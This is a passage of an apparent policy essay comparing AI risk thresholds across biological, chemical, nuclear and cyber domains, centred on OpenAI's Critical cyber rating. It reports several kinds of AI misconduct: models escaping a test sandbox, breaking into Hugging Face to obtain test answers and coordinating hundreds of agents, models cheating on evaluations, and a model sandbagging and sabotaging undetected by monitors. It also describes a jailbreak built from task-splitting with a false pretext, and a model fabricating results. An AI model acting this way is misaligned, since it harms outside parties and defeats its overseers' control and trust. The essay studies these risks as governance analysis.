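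A radiological attacker can skip the hardest part of this pathway by stealing an existing source, though handling it without receiving a disabling dose may be difficult. The hospitals and factories that hold these sources can do most of the prevention by guarding them properly.

### Cyberattacks

In cyber, a model can take over several stages and not only advise on them.

| Stage | What a model can do itself | What else the attacker needs | Who could stop it |
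|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Nothing, if a person chooses the attack | A motive, which may simply be money | Police, sanctions, fear of retaliation |
| Knowledge | Search software for flaws | A choice of target | The model's developer |
| Materials | Use tools and rented computers | Accounts, money and often a first point of entry | Hosting companies, the model's developer |
| Production | Write and test attack code | Sometimes a copy of the target's equipment | Software makers, by repairing the flaw first |
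| Delivery | Break in and move between machines | Time without detection | The target's security staff |
| Effect | Steal, encrypt or erase data, or send commands to machinery | A target whose failure hurts people | Operators with backups and manual controls |

(A model can also attack somebody without being told to. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its own cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations.)

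None of these stages requires handling anything dangerous, and a failed attempt rarely injures the attacker. Causing physical effects is harder than stealing data. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, depended on detailed knowledge of one plant, and its makers reportedly tested it on real centrifuges first. Chin points out that cyberattacks lead to harm less directly than CBRN weapons do because so much depends on the target.

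### The 32-step network attack

AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to see how much of an attack a model can carry out without help. The network has about 20 machines in four sections. An attacker starts with a foothold inside and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

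In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete success. Other models followed within months.

| Model | Reported | Complete attacks | Average steps, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | By May 2026 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | |
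| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Strongest closed models | By August 2026 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the earlier figure for GPT-5.5. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the later one and the result for the newer Mythos Preview. The last three rows draw on UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports that four publicly released closed models had completed the attack.

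Ten attempts are too few to show that a model that succeeds seven times is better than one that succeeds six. AISI also reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which is another reason to give little weight to small differences. The overall trend is much clearer, since at least five models had completed the attack by August and none had before April.

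Low success rates are less reassuring here than in a laboratory, because an attacker can simply run the model again. If Kimi K3 had a 1 in 10 chance on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten would be:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

Each cyber attempt is also cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that a full-length run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. By contrast, a novice in Hong's trial who ruined a batch of cells had to grow another.

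But the simulation was easier than a real attack because it had a deliberate path to the goal, gave the attacker initial access and had no security staff. It also did not penalize a model for setting off alarms. In a real company, the first clumsy attempt might alert someone who would block the next nine. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones.

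A second AISI simulation, "Cooling Tower", involves industrial control systems, which an attacker would need to reach to damage a factory or a power station. The early version of Mythos Preview failed, although it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part and not on the industrial equipment. The newer version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. This simulation is closer to how a cyberattack could kill people, but like the first, it had no active defenders.

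### Real software and a real campaign

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company working with OpenAI, describes 226 challenges that tested the model against current, off-the-shelf software and devices with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database, a browser component and a mobile device. It solved a larger share of the "Hard" challenges than of the "Medium" ones, so Irregular's predictions of difficulty are only a rough guide.

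Astra solved none of the hardest group of challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In a separate set of evasion tasks, Astra succeeded 52 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for its predecessor. If those tasks measure the ability to avoid detection, they are directly relevant to what AISI's simulations left out. The browser attack worked only with a standard layer of protection switched off, and attacking an ordinary user's browser would have required a second flaw.

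OpenAI nevertheless judged that Astra had reached its "Critical" cyber threshold, one version of which requires working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems". The two conclusions may be compatible, because OpenAI also relied on its own experts' tests of hardened browsers and operating systems, and a system can be well protected without being fully hardened. Still, the disagreement over what counts as "hardened" leaves a wide range of possible danger.

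In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting a model write and run software, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion.

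Claude is trained to refuse such work, but the attackers got past this by dividing the work into innocent-looking tasks and claiming to work for a security firm that was testing its clients' defences. Claude also fabricated some results, so the attackers had to check them. It sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery.

Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for others to verify its account, and the 80 to 90 percent figure is the company's own. Still, unlike the simulations, the case involved real organisations with their own defences, and it is evidence that a year before Astra, a model could do much of the work in an attack. Because the campaign stole information and had few known successes, it is not evidence of extreme harm.

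Anthropic noticed the campaign because the attackers were using its servers, and it banned their accounts. It could have done neither if they had run a downloaded model on their own machines.

### Repairs, vaccines and DNA orders

A model that finds a flaw for an attacker can find the same flaw for the people who maintain the software. Irregular and OpenAI are reporting the flaws that Astra discovered to the organisations responsible. Defenders have some advantages, because they can search their own code before releasing it and one repair can protect every customer who installs it.

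A model can write a software repair in an hour, but that doesn't speed up installation, which is often the slower part. In March 2017, more than three months before the NotPetya attack, Microsoft released a repair for one of the flaws the attack exploited, yet many companies still had unprotected machines. A hospital may hesitate to restart equipment that patients depend on, and a factory may wait for a planned shutdown.

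Publishing a repair can help attackers for a while, because it shows where the flaw was. ExploitBench, a test built at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model a description of a known browser flaw and its repair, and measures how close the model gets to a working attack. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 did not achieve full control in any of 41 cases, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. Astra later got a full score, counting its best results over five attempts, although OpenAI suspects that some of the flaws were in its training data. If attackers can use a repair to build a working attack within hours, an organisation that takes a month to install the repair is much more exposed than it used to be.

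AISI's comparison of open and closed models gives a rough idea of how long defenders have to prepare. In July 2026, AISI found that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap gives defenders with access to the closed models useful time to prepare, but it helps an organisation much less if its equipment is old and it has nobody to update it. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's most advanced cyber abilities first to testers and then more widely for defence.

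Vaccines take longer than software repairs and have to be given to people one at a time. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and developers designed candidate vaccines within days or weeks. Britain authorised the first vaccine to pass a large trial in December, by which time the world had recorded about 1.5 million deaths. Testing and manufacturing took up almost all of the time in between, and an AI model could shorten them only in part. A vaccine also differs from a software repair because it can't help people the disease has already killed.

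Many companies that make synthetic DNA compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who is buying. This screening can stop an attack before production starts, but only if it is already in place when the order arrives and the buyer can't find a supplier that doesn't screen.

Models could weaken this defence too. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested whether Astra could devise ways around screening. A version without the usual refusals produced the first answer to earn full marks, but the expert reviewers doubted that the answer would work reliably. That version's average score was about the same as its predecessor's. Companies can update screening software much faster than anyone can develop a vaccine, so in this one respect biological defence resembles computer security.

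Defenders can mostly learn from early losses to ransomware, and Karnofsky thinks the same could be true of AI-assisted fraud. They can't learn this way from a first successful pandemic attack, because the early losses could themselves be the catastrophe. Antidotes and detectors for chemical weapons have to be near the victims before an attack, and nearly all useful defence against nuclear weapons comes before the explosion.

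### Is expertise the bottleneck?

Many company thresholds rest on the assumption that dangerous people mainly lack expertise, and that a sufficiently capable model would supply it. This is most plausible in biology. Only 6.6 percent of participants in Hong's study completed the core tasks with the internet alone, even though they were given the materials and equipment. But some of the expertise they lacked was practical judgement rather than information, and the chatbots of 2025 conveyed that judgement poorly. Some practical skills are also less scarce than experts thought, since more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells.

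Expertise is one of several obstacles to making chemical weapons, and Aum Shinrikyo had a fair amount of it. Expertise is not the main obstacle to building nuclear weapons, as the Livermore experiment shows.

In cyber, the rule fits novices but not the group in Anthropic's report, which could presumably hack without help and mainly gained extra labour. Karnofsky's proposed thresholds reflect this. In both domains they cover help to a state programme. The weapons thresholds also cover advice to a non-expert, while the cyber thresholds also cover a dramatic increase in the rate at which anyone finds or exploits valuable flaws.

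The rule also leaves out intent. Ransomware makes money, so many people already want to use it and would adopt a better tool immediately. Far fewer people want to release a pathogen, because doing so earns them nothing and could kill their own families. This makes biological attacks rarer at any given level of model ability, although one person is enough to start an epidemic.

Some laboratories already let customers order experiments online for robots to carry out. If these become common and cheap, the contrast between domains could narrow, because a model could direct production as well as describe it, and a lack of hands-on skill would hold back fewer people. The laboratories' owners could then check orders, much as DNA suppliers do now. No similar service for producing plutonium is in prospect.

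The entries below describe typical cases of deliberate attack, and individual attacks can differ a good deal.

| | Biological | Chemical | Nuclear | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | State programme, skilled insider or small group | State or well-funded group | State | Criminals or states, with a model doing much of the work |
| Bottleneck | Hands-on skill, then obtaining the agent | Making and spreading enough of the chemical | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Skilled labour, and getting past good defences |
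| Speed | Weeks or months to make; days or longer before people fall ill | Months to make; minutes or hours to injure | Years to make; instant effect | Hours to months to break in; effects may be instant |
| Visibility | Low; an attack may look like a natural outbreak | Moderate; purchases and fumes can give it away | High during production, though not certain | Low until data disappears or machines stop |
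| Repeatability | Hard to make again, but a contagious agent spreads by itself | Every attack needs another batch | Every weapon needs more material | Cheap until defenders close the route |
| Defence | DNA screening, disease surveillance, vaccines | Control of ingredients, detectors, antidotes | Control of materials, inspections, deterrence | Repairs, monitoring, backups, manual controls |
| Reversibility | Deaths are permanent; a new disease may never disappear | Deaths and some injuries are permanent; crews can clean most sites | Deaths are permanent; contamination can last for decades | Owners can often restore data, but not stolen secrets, wrecked machinery or lives |

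## What happens when different domains share one threshold label

OpenAI ranks biological and cyber risks with the same two labels, "High" and "Critical", although attacks in the two domains need different skills and leave defenders very different amounts of time. To define the labels for each domain, OpenAI works out how a model could lead to severe harm, describes the specific abilities it would need, and attaches duties to those abilities that are similar across domains.

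In general, a High model significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, while a Critical model opens a new route "with no ready precedent". OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model. At Critical it also needs them during development, even if it never plans to release the model. OpenAI fills in the two ranks as follows:

| | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity |
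|---|---|---|
| High: what the model can do | Give novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Remove bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| High: the harm | More likely and more frequent terrorist attacks with known agents | Many more attacks of existing kinds, which may upset the balance between attackers and defenders |
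| Critical: what the model can do | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, when connected to equipment, make a regulated or new biological threat without human help | Find unknown flaws and build working exploits in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a broad goal |
| Critical: the harm | Possibly millions of deaths, with few defences available | Catastrophe from one actor hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure |

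In biology, the step from High to Critical mainly changes who gets help and what they can make, while in cyber it changes how well protected the target is and how little direction the model needs.

Neither step measures the amount of harm, so a Critical cyber model is not necessarily more dangerous than a High biology model. A model that could coach thousands of novices through making a pathogen that spreads easily would be only High if the pathogen was already known, because the users are novices and the threat is not new. A model that could break into many hardened factories by itself would be Critical, though the first could well kill more people.

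### From ChatGPT agent to GPT-6 Cyber

| Date | Model | Label |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cyber |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cyber, High in biology |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | Critical in cyber |

OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its models were approaching High in biology, and it gave ChatGPT agent that label a month later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In cybersecurity, OpenAI's best reported score on capture-the-flag exercises, where a model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text, rose from 27 percent in August 2025 to 76 percent in November. The company then began to plan as though every new model could reach High in cybersecurity.

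Cyber went from High to Critical in seven months. Biology was still at High 14 months after ChatGPT agent's release, so the gap between High and Critical evidently isn't the same in both domains.

The evidence for Astra's two labels was also quite different. For cyber, OpenAI had experts test the model on a widely used browser, giving it the source code and up to 64 helper agents but no hints. After 29 hours, Astra had an attack that broke out of the browser and could run commands on the computer. The experts then noticed that the test copy lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public version. In a separate test, it went from an ordinary user's privileges to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

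The label seems reasonable as a cautious judgement, because the two targets, a browser and an operating system, are used almost everywhere and OpenAI also had other test results. On their own, two targets are weak evidence for "many hardened real-world critical systems".

For biology, OpenAI used four prediction tasks as stand-ins for designing a new pathogen:

| Task | Astra's best reported score | OpenAI's provisional threshold |
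|---|---|---|
| Predict which variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy will assemble properly | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Predict how small changes affect a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Predict which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Predict mutations in a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra missed all four biology thresholds, so OpenAI did not treat it as Critical in that domain. OpenAI set the thresholds partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and concedes that setting them was difficult. The biology tasks are much further from the feared harm than breaking into a real browser is. OpenAI therefore inferred "not Critical" in biology from related skills, whereas it based "Critical" in cyber on something Astra did.

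### How OpenAI released a Critical model

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). This was the first time it mattered that the instruction at Critical was to halt development until OpenAI had specified safeguards.

OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new controls. Some training and testing continued in August, while the largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. That month OpenAI also reported a two-week pause in training models for release, which began as a response to the Hugging Face breach. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical label and declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, and it released the model two days later.

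On a strict reading, OpenAI should have halted all development of Astra until it had a complete Critical standard. The company could answer that the rule only requires it to *specify* safeguards, which it began doing within a day, and that the label wasn't final until September. The wording probably allows this, but then "halt further development" is a weaker promise than it sounds, because a company that can write down its safeguards quickly barely has to stop.

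In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI required safeguards against two routes to harm. The safeguards had to robustly prevent malicious users from using the model to attack hardened systems. They also had to detect and contain harmful actions the model took without permission, both inside the company and after release.

Against malicious users, OpenAI relied on several layers:

- Astra refused 91.5 percent of harmful requests in a set of tests designed to trick it, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.
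- Automated filters checked conversations and blocked dangerous answers that got past the refusals.
- Accounts that looked risky got a stricter version of the model's behaviour.

Four outside firms found no way around these protections that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. But OpenAI's own automated searches found new ways to get help with exploits, and the company added protections against them.

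OpenAI addressed the model's own conduct by training Astra to stay within its permissions and adding a monitor that reads its reasoning and actions and can stop a task. In one test, researchers planted tempting targets in the systems around a set of very hard or impossible hacking problems. GPT-5.6 Sol pursued those targets in 56 percent of runs, and Astra did so in none.

The monitor is the weaker part. It runs alongside the model, so harm can occur before it intervenes. Astra was also harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI points out that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall, which is reassuring about ordinary behaviour, but a monitor is mainly needed for when the model misbehaves.

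OpenAI justified the release by judging, rather than calculating, that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, made a recommendation based on a confidential report, and the company's leaders made the decision. OpenAI published only a summary, partly because the details could help attackers.

OpenAI's 2023 framework took safeguards into account when rating models, and the company could deploy only those rated "Medium" or below. Astra's release would have broken that rule if the model had still rated Critical with its safeguards in place. Since 2025, the label has described what the underlying model can do, and OpenAI has judged the safeguards separately. A Critical model on general sale is therefore consistent with the current rules.

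### The rewrite that has not appeared

OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company thought the document no longer fitted the systems it was building. No new version seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and OpenAI was still using the Critical label in November.

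OpenAI has changed its practice anyway. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. The company now also prepares safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. It held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet the company's standards.

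These changes may be improvements, but the safeguards for Critical models are still described in scattered blog posts and reports on individual models. Until OpenAI publishes a general standard, outsiders can compare the next release with Astra's but can't easily check whether either met a rule OpenAI had set in advance.

### Vetted access to hacking abilities

Most Astra users can't use the abilities that led to its Critical label. OpenAI makes more of them available to members of Daybreak, a programme for people who defend computer systems. It expanded the programme in August 2026, when many defenders were complaining that AI models refused their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

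Daybreak has two tiers, Blue and Red. Blue removes the system-level cyber filters from a general model and suits work such as reviewing code and responding to attacks. Red gives access to models OpenAI trained specifically for security research, including building exploits to prove that a flaw is real. Organisations can apply for their teams, and individuals can apply after proving their identity. Individual members must turn on stronger account security to use Blue, because anyone who took over a trusted account would gain its privileges.

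With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4 percent of tasks that involved writing an exploit to demonstrate a flaw, compared with 92 percent with Blue. For authorised practice attacks, the figure rose from 7.4 to 76.9 percent. But even with Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5 percent of a broader set of advanced cyber requests, so the tier does not remove all the safeguards.

On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers, and all approved Red customers were to get access within weeks. NDTV reported OpenAI's claim that its researchers had used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla rated as high severity. OpenAI also claimed that they had used it to develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers.

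The Linux search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw, according to TechCrunch, as cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. That article also relays a report that the owners had already patched everything. NDTV more cautiously reports that Mozilla had begun to release fixes and that OpenAI had sent the Linux maintainers details of 304 critical findings with proposed patches.

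OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra does not refuse. Both models are rated Critical because there is no higher rank. The label distinguishes Astra from its predecessor but not from this stronger successor, so it will provide little information about further progress in cyber.

Some security researchers argue that even this access is too narrow, because the limits on Blue leave them worse off than attackers, who can download a model and remove its safeguards. The complaint has some merit, but downloadable models were still several months behind the best closed ones in mid-2026. Releasing GPT-6 Cyber to everyone would therefore also give attackers a more capable model several months sooner.

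### Could OpenAI release a Critical biology model in the same way?

Nothing in the framework rules it out. For a Critical model in biology, as in cyber, OpenAI must halt until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI already runs a vetted-access programme for biology, but only organisations can join, and OpenAI blocks the most dangerous kinds of help even for them. It has also started to prepare for a Critical biology model, partly through a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders.

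There is a good case for some access. A model that could design a dangerous new virus could probably also help design a vaccine against it, or predict which natural viruses are close to infecting people. Defenders have more reason to start early in biology than in cyber, because vaccines take so long to test and manufacture. Vetting should also be easier, since most serious virology happens in institutions that know their staff and already have safety committees. And if responsible laboratories can't use such a model, they may face an attacker who has a similar one from a less careful developer.

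One argument against a shared label is that discoveries in some domains stay dangerous longer than in others. When GPT-6 Cyber finds 588 unknown flaws in Linux, each one stops being useful against any machine whose owner installs the repair. If a model instead listed 588 new ways to make a biological virus more dangerous, each would need its own countermeasure, and a single leaked copy of the list could be harmful for decades.

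Vetting also suits the High level better than the Critical level. It works well at the High level, where the worry is novices, because novices don't work in accredited laboratories. But the first half of the Critical definition concerns experts, who would pass. The Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters would presumably have passed.

Even a small failure rate adds up. With invented numbers, suppose that OpenAI approved 200 organisations, and that each had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of letting somebody misuse the model. The chance of at least one misuse in a year would be:

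1 − 0.9999^200 ≈ 0.02

A 2 percent yearly chance of serious misuse might be acceptable for a hacking tool that helps thousands of defenders, but it would be very hard to accept for a tool that could help kill millions of people, even if most attempts failed.

OpenAI's current biological safeguards also depend on the attacker needing a lot of help. The company worries less about one dangerous answer getting past them because it expects a novice to need repeated, tailored advice over many steps. But OpenAI lists "creative ideation" among the bottlenecks at the Critical level, and an expert who lacks only the right idea could get it from a single answer.

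An equivalent of Daybreak for Critical biology would be hard to defend. It would be easier to justify giving access to a handful of secure laboratories, with the model running on their premises and a second person approving sensitive work. OpenAI might also release the general model to everyone with its most dangerous biological abilities blocked, as it did for cyber with Astra. But the biological blocks would have to be much more reliable than the cyber ones, because nobody could send out a fix if they failed.

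### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's labels

Anthropic includes the domain in its threshold names, which distinguishes these thresholds from those for cyber risks. CB-1 covers known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers novel ones. They correspond roughly to OpenAI's High and Critical levels in biology, though CB-2 concerns a team and OpenAI's wording concerns an individual expert.

Anthropic's voluntary policy has no cyber threshold, so a model with the same hacking abilities as Astra would not require an announcement like the one OpenAI had to make in August.

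Anthropic used to have a shared label that referred to a package of security measures and safeguards, not to the danger itself. In May 2025 it applied this label, "AI Safety Level 3", to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had passed a CBRN threshold. Another danger could require the same measures without being considered equally severe.

The companies also attach different consequences to their thresholds. Anthropic once committed to pausing training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. It weakened that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), on the grounds that a pause by one careful developer could leave the world less safe if others carried on. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, if another developer has released a High or Critical model without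 comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, provided that the overall risk does not meaningfully increase. This exception is narrower than Anthropic's argument, which also covers competitors that are still training their models. Two companies could therefore apply the same label to identical abilities and still act differently.

Google DeepMind also names its thresholds by domain, such as "CBRN uplift 1" and "Cyber uplift 1", but it calls all of them *Critical* Capability Levels, which are easy to confuse with OpenAI's top rank. Google DeepMind's cyber level concerns significant help with high-impact attacks, and is probably closer to OpenAI's High. A Google model reported to have reached a "critical" level in cyber would therefore not necessarily be able to do what Astra did.

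Separate levels for each domain let Google DeepMind vary its response. In its February 2025 framework, the company recommended the same protection against theft for models that reached its CBRN or cyber levels, and stronger protection for models that could automate AI research. It also sets an alert threshold below each level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold but not the cyber level.

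### Clear duties and false equivalence

Shared labels are useful inside a company because a manager who hears "Critical" knows that safeguards have to be in place during development, without having to learn virology or computer security. Applying the same duty across domains also makes it harder to treat one leniently for commercial reasons. Cyberattacks rarely kill anyone, and hacking skill comes with the coding skill that customers pay for, so OpenAI had a strong incentive to treat Astra leniently. The label still led to delays and to monitoring that OpenAI estimates uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

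Shared labels also help outsiders follow one company over time. Anyone could see that OpenAI's cyber rating rose between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra while its biology rating stayed the same, and could ask for the evidence.

A shared label will mislead people into thinking that the danger is the same in each domain. A legislator who learns that one model is rated Critical in cyber and another in biology would naturally assume that they call for similar laws. OpenAI's definitions don't support this assumption, since one refers to millions of deaths and the other gives no figure.

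The more serious problem is precedent. OpenAI has now released two Critical models. If neither causes a disaster, people inside and outside the company will come to think of Critical as a level that good safeguards can handle. When the first Critical biology model arrives, someone will surely point out that the company has released Critical models before. The shared label makes this argument sound reasonable, but it would be a bad one, because defenders can learn from a few failures of Astra's safeguards in a way they couldn't with safeguards against a new pandemic.

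OpenAI could keep most of the benefits of a shared label by keeping one set of minimum duties for each rank and adding a stricter rule for any domain in which the first failure could be irreversible. One of the framework's existing criteria for tracking a risk is whether the harm is "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI could also use that test to decide which Critical models to release.

In late 2026, OpenAI instead called on leading developers to agree on shared thresholds for how intelligent their systems may become, and to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. It suggested combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with other tests, and described perplexity as the nearest thing to an IQ score. A general scale might work for the risk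 that a model escapes human control, which has no particular domain, but it would work badly for weapons and hacking. Astra could break into a hardened browser but reached none of the thresholds for designing pathogens, and a single intelligence score would not have shown that difference.

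## Sorting risks by cause instead of by subject

"Cyber" covers two different dangers. A criminal can use a model to attack a hospital, and a model can use the same hacking skill to escape the environment its developer confined it to. Hacking does the harm in the hospital attack, but an escaping model uses it only to get out, and what the model does next may have little to do with computers.

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* puts both dangers under cyber. When it chooses safeguards, OpenAI also considers a malicious user and a misaligned model separately. For a misaligned model, it can argue that the model:

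- can't carry out the harmful task by itself
- applies human values even in unfamiliar situations
- follows instructions that rule out the harm, even when they are vague
- works under oversight that would catch and stop it
- lacks the access it would need

In this framework, when protections are due depends largely on a risk's subject, but its cause determines which ones would work. An incident in July 2026 showed that these two ways of sorting risks can fit together awkwardly.

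### What happened to Hugging Face

OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It ran the test in an isolated environment and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. According to OpenAI (2026), the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. They escaped the environment onto the internet, inferred that the company Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to take them. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that the models "were told to hack" but not to leave the test environment.

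The main victim was Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company had found no tampering with its public models and datasets. Staff rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, told the police, and advised users to replace their access tokens. Nobody was hurt, but OpenAI later found that its models had also entered four accounts on four other services.

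The incident was larger than it first seemed. METR's independent investigation found that around 1,200 agents discovered a message board and used it to communicate, and that 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. The behaviour had emerged in May, according to CyberScoop (2026), and OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

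### Cyberattack or loss of control?

On a list of subjects such as the US senators' (biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear), the breach can only be classed as cyber. If a list also includes loss of control, the breach may fit there too, depending on the definition. The EU Code's definition covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which seems to include the breach. The narrower definition used by Bengio and colleagues probably doesn't, because people stopped the agents and had a clear way to regain control.

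The choice of entry affects what OpenAI's voluntary framework requires. The table assumes that the models were at least "High" in cyber.

| Entry in the framework | Duty | Bearing on the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, misuse | Safeguards against malicious users before external release | None; the only users were OpenAI's own researchers |
| Cybersecurity, misalignment | Safeguards against a misaligned model for large-scale internal deployment | Direct, if a test counts as deployment |
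| Long-range Autonomy | A report on safeguards against misalignment | Direct, though the category is still at the research stage |
| Undermining Safeguards | Evidence that the safeguards hold up against the model's ability to defeat them | Direct, once somebody has discovered that ability |

Calling the breach "cyber" therefore does little to identify which safeguards were relevant. Even perfect misuse safeguards might not have prevented it, because nobody was misusing the models. The misalignment duty is the relevant one, and OpenAI deserves some credit for including it in the cyber category. It is less clear whether that duty applied. A group of 1,200 agents is certainly large-scale, but a company could argue that it was testing the models and hadn't deployed them.

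California's law treats the breach the same way whether it is classed as a cyberattack or as loss of control. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, starting at bodily injury. A model could break into a hundred companies without causing that level of harm. New York and Illinois define reportable incidents identically. State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believed his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

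### The 2024 objection to the senators' list

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, had raised this problem two years earlier in a reply to the senators on 17 May 2024, the last day for comments. MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) welcomed the proposal but objected that it dealt only with misuse. It argued that a capable model could also cause a catastrophe in the hands of a well-meaning, competent user.

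MIRI called this "risk from model autonomy". One of its examples was a model that launches a cyberattack to get more resources or information, which fairly describes what happened to Hugging Face. The risk comes from the model's own behaviour, so it can appear during training or internal testing. MIRI therefore wanted developers to test for autonomy throughout development, while the senators' licence came just before release. It also wanted cybersecurity standards that would stop a model from escaping, in addition to keeping thieves out.

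The breach supports MIRI on both points. A licence before release would have come too late, because the prototype was never meant for release. The senators' list would have been of some use, since a cyber evaluation would have shown that the models could hack. But it would have led a regulator to ask who might gain access to that skill, when the more urgent question was what the models would do with it unprompted.

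The breach happened during an evaluation in development, so following MIRI's advice to test earlier and more often would create more chances for this kind of accident unless containment improves first.

### Three schemes that start from causes

Bengio and colleagues divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, based roughly on whether the harm starts with a person who intends it, a system that behaves in ways nobody wanted, or the spread of AI through society. Within these categories, they group risks by subject. Malicious use has separate parts on criminal activity, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. Malfunctions has one part on unreliable systems and another on loss of control. The most obvious gap is harm that results when a well-meaning person uses a model that works properly.

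The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database of risks that researchers collected from other people's lists. *The AI risk repository* (2026) counts 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, and gives as its motive that people use the same word for different problems and different words for the same one. It has two schemes, which a user can apply separately or together, as MIT Sloan explains. The causal scheme records three facts about each risk:

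- the entity that causes it (a human, an AI or other)
- whether the outcome is intentional, unintentional or other
- whether it happens before deployment, after deployment or other

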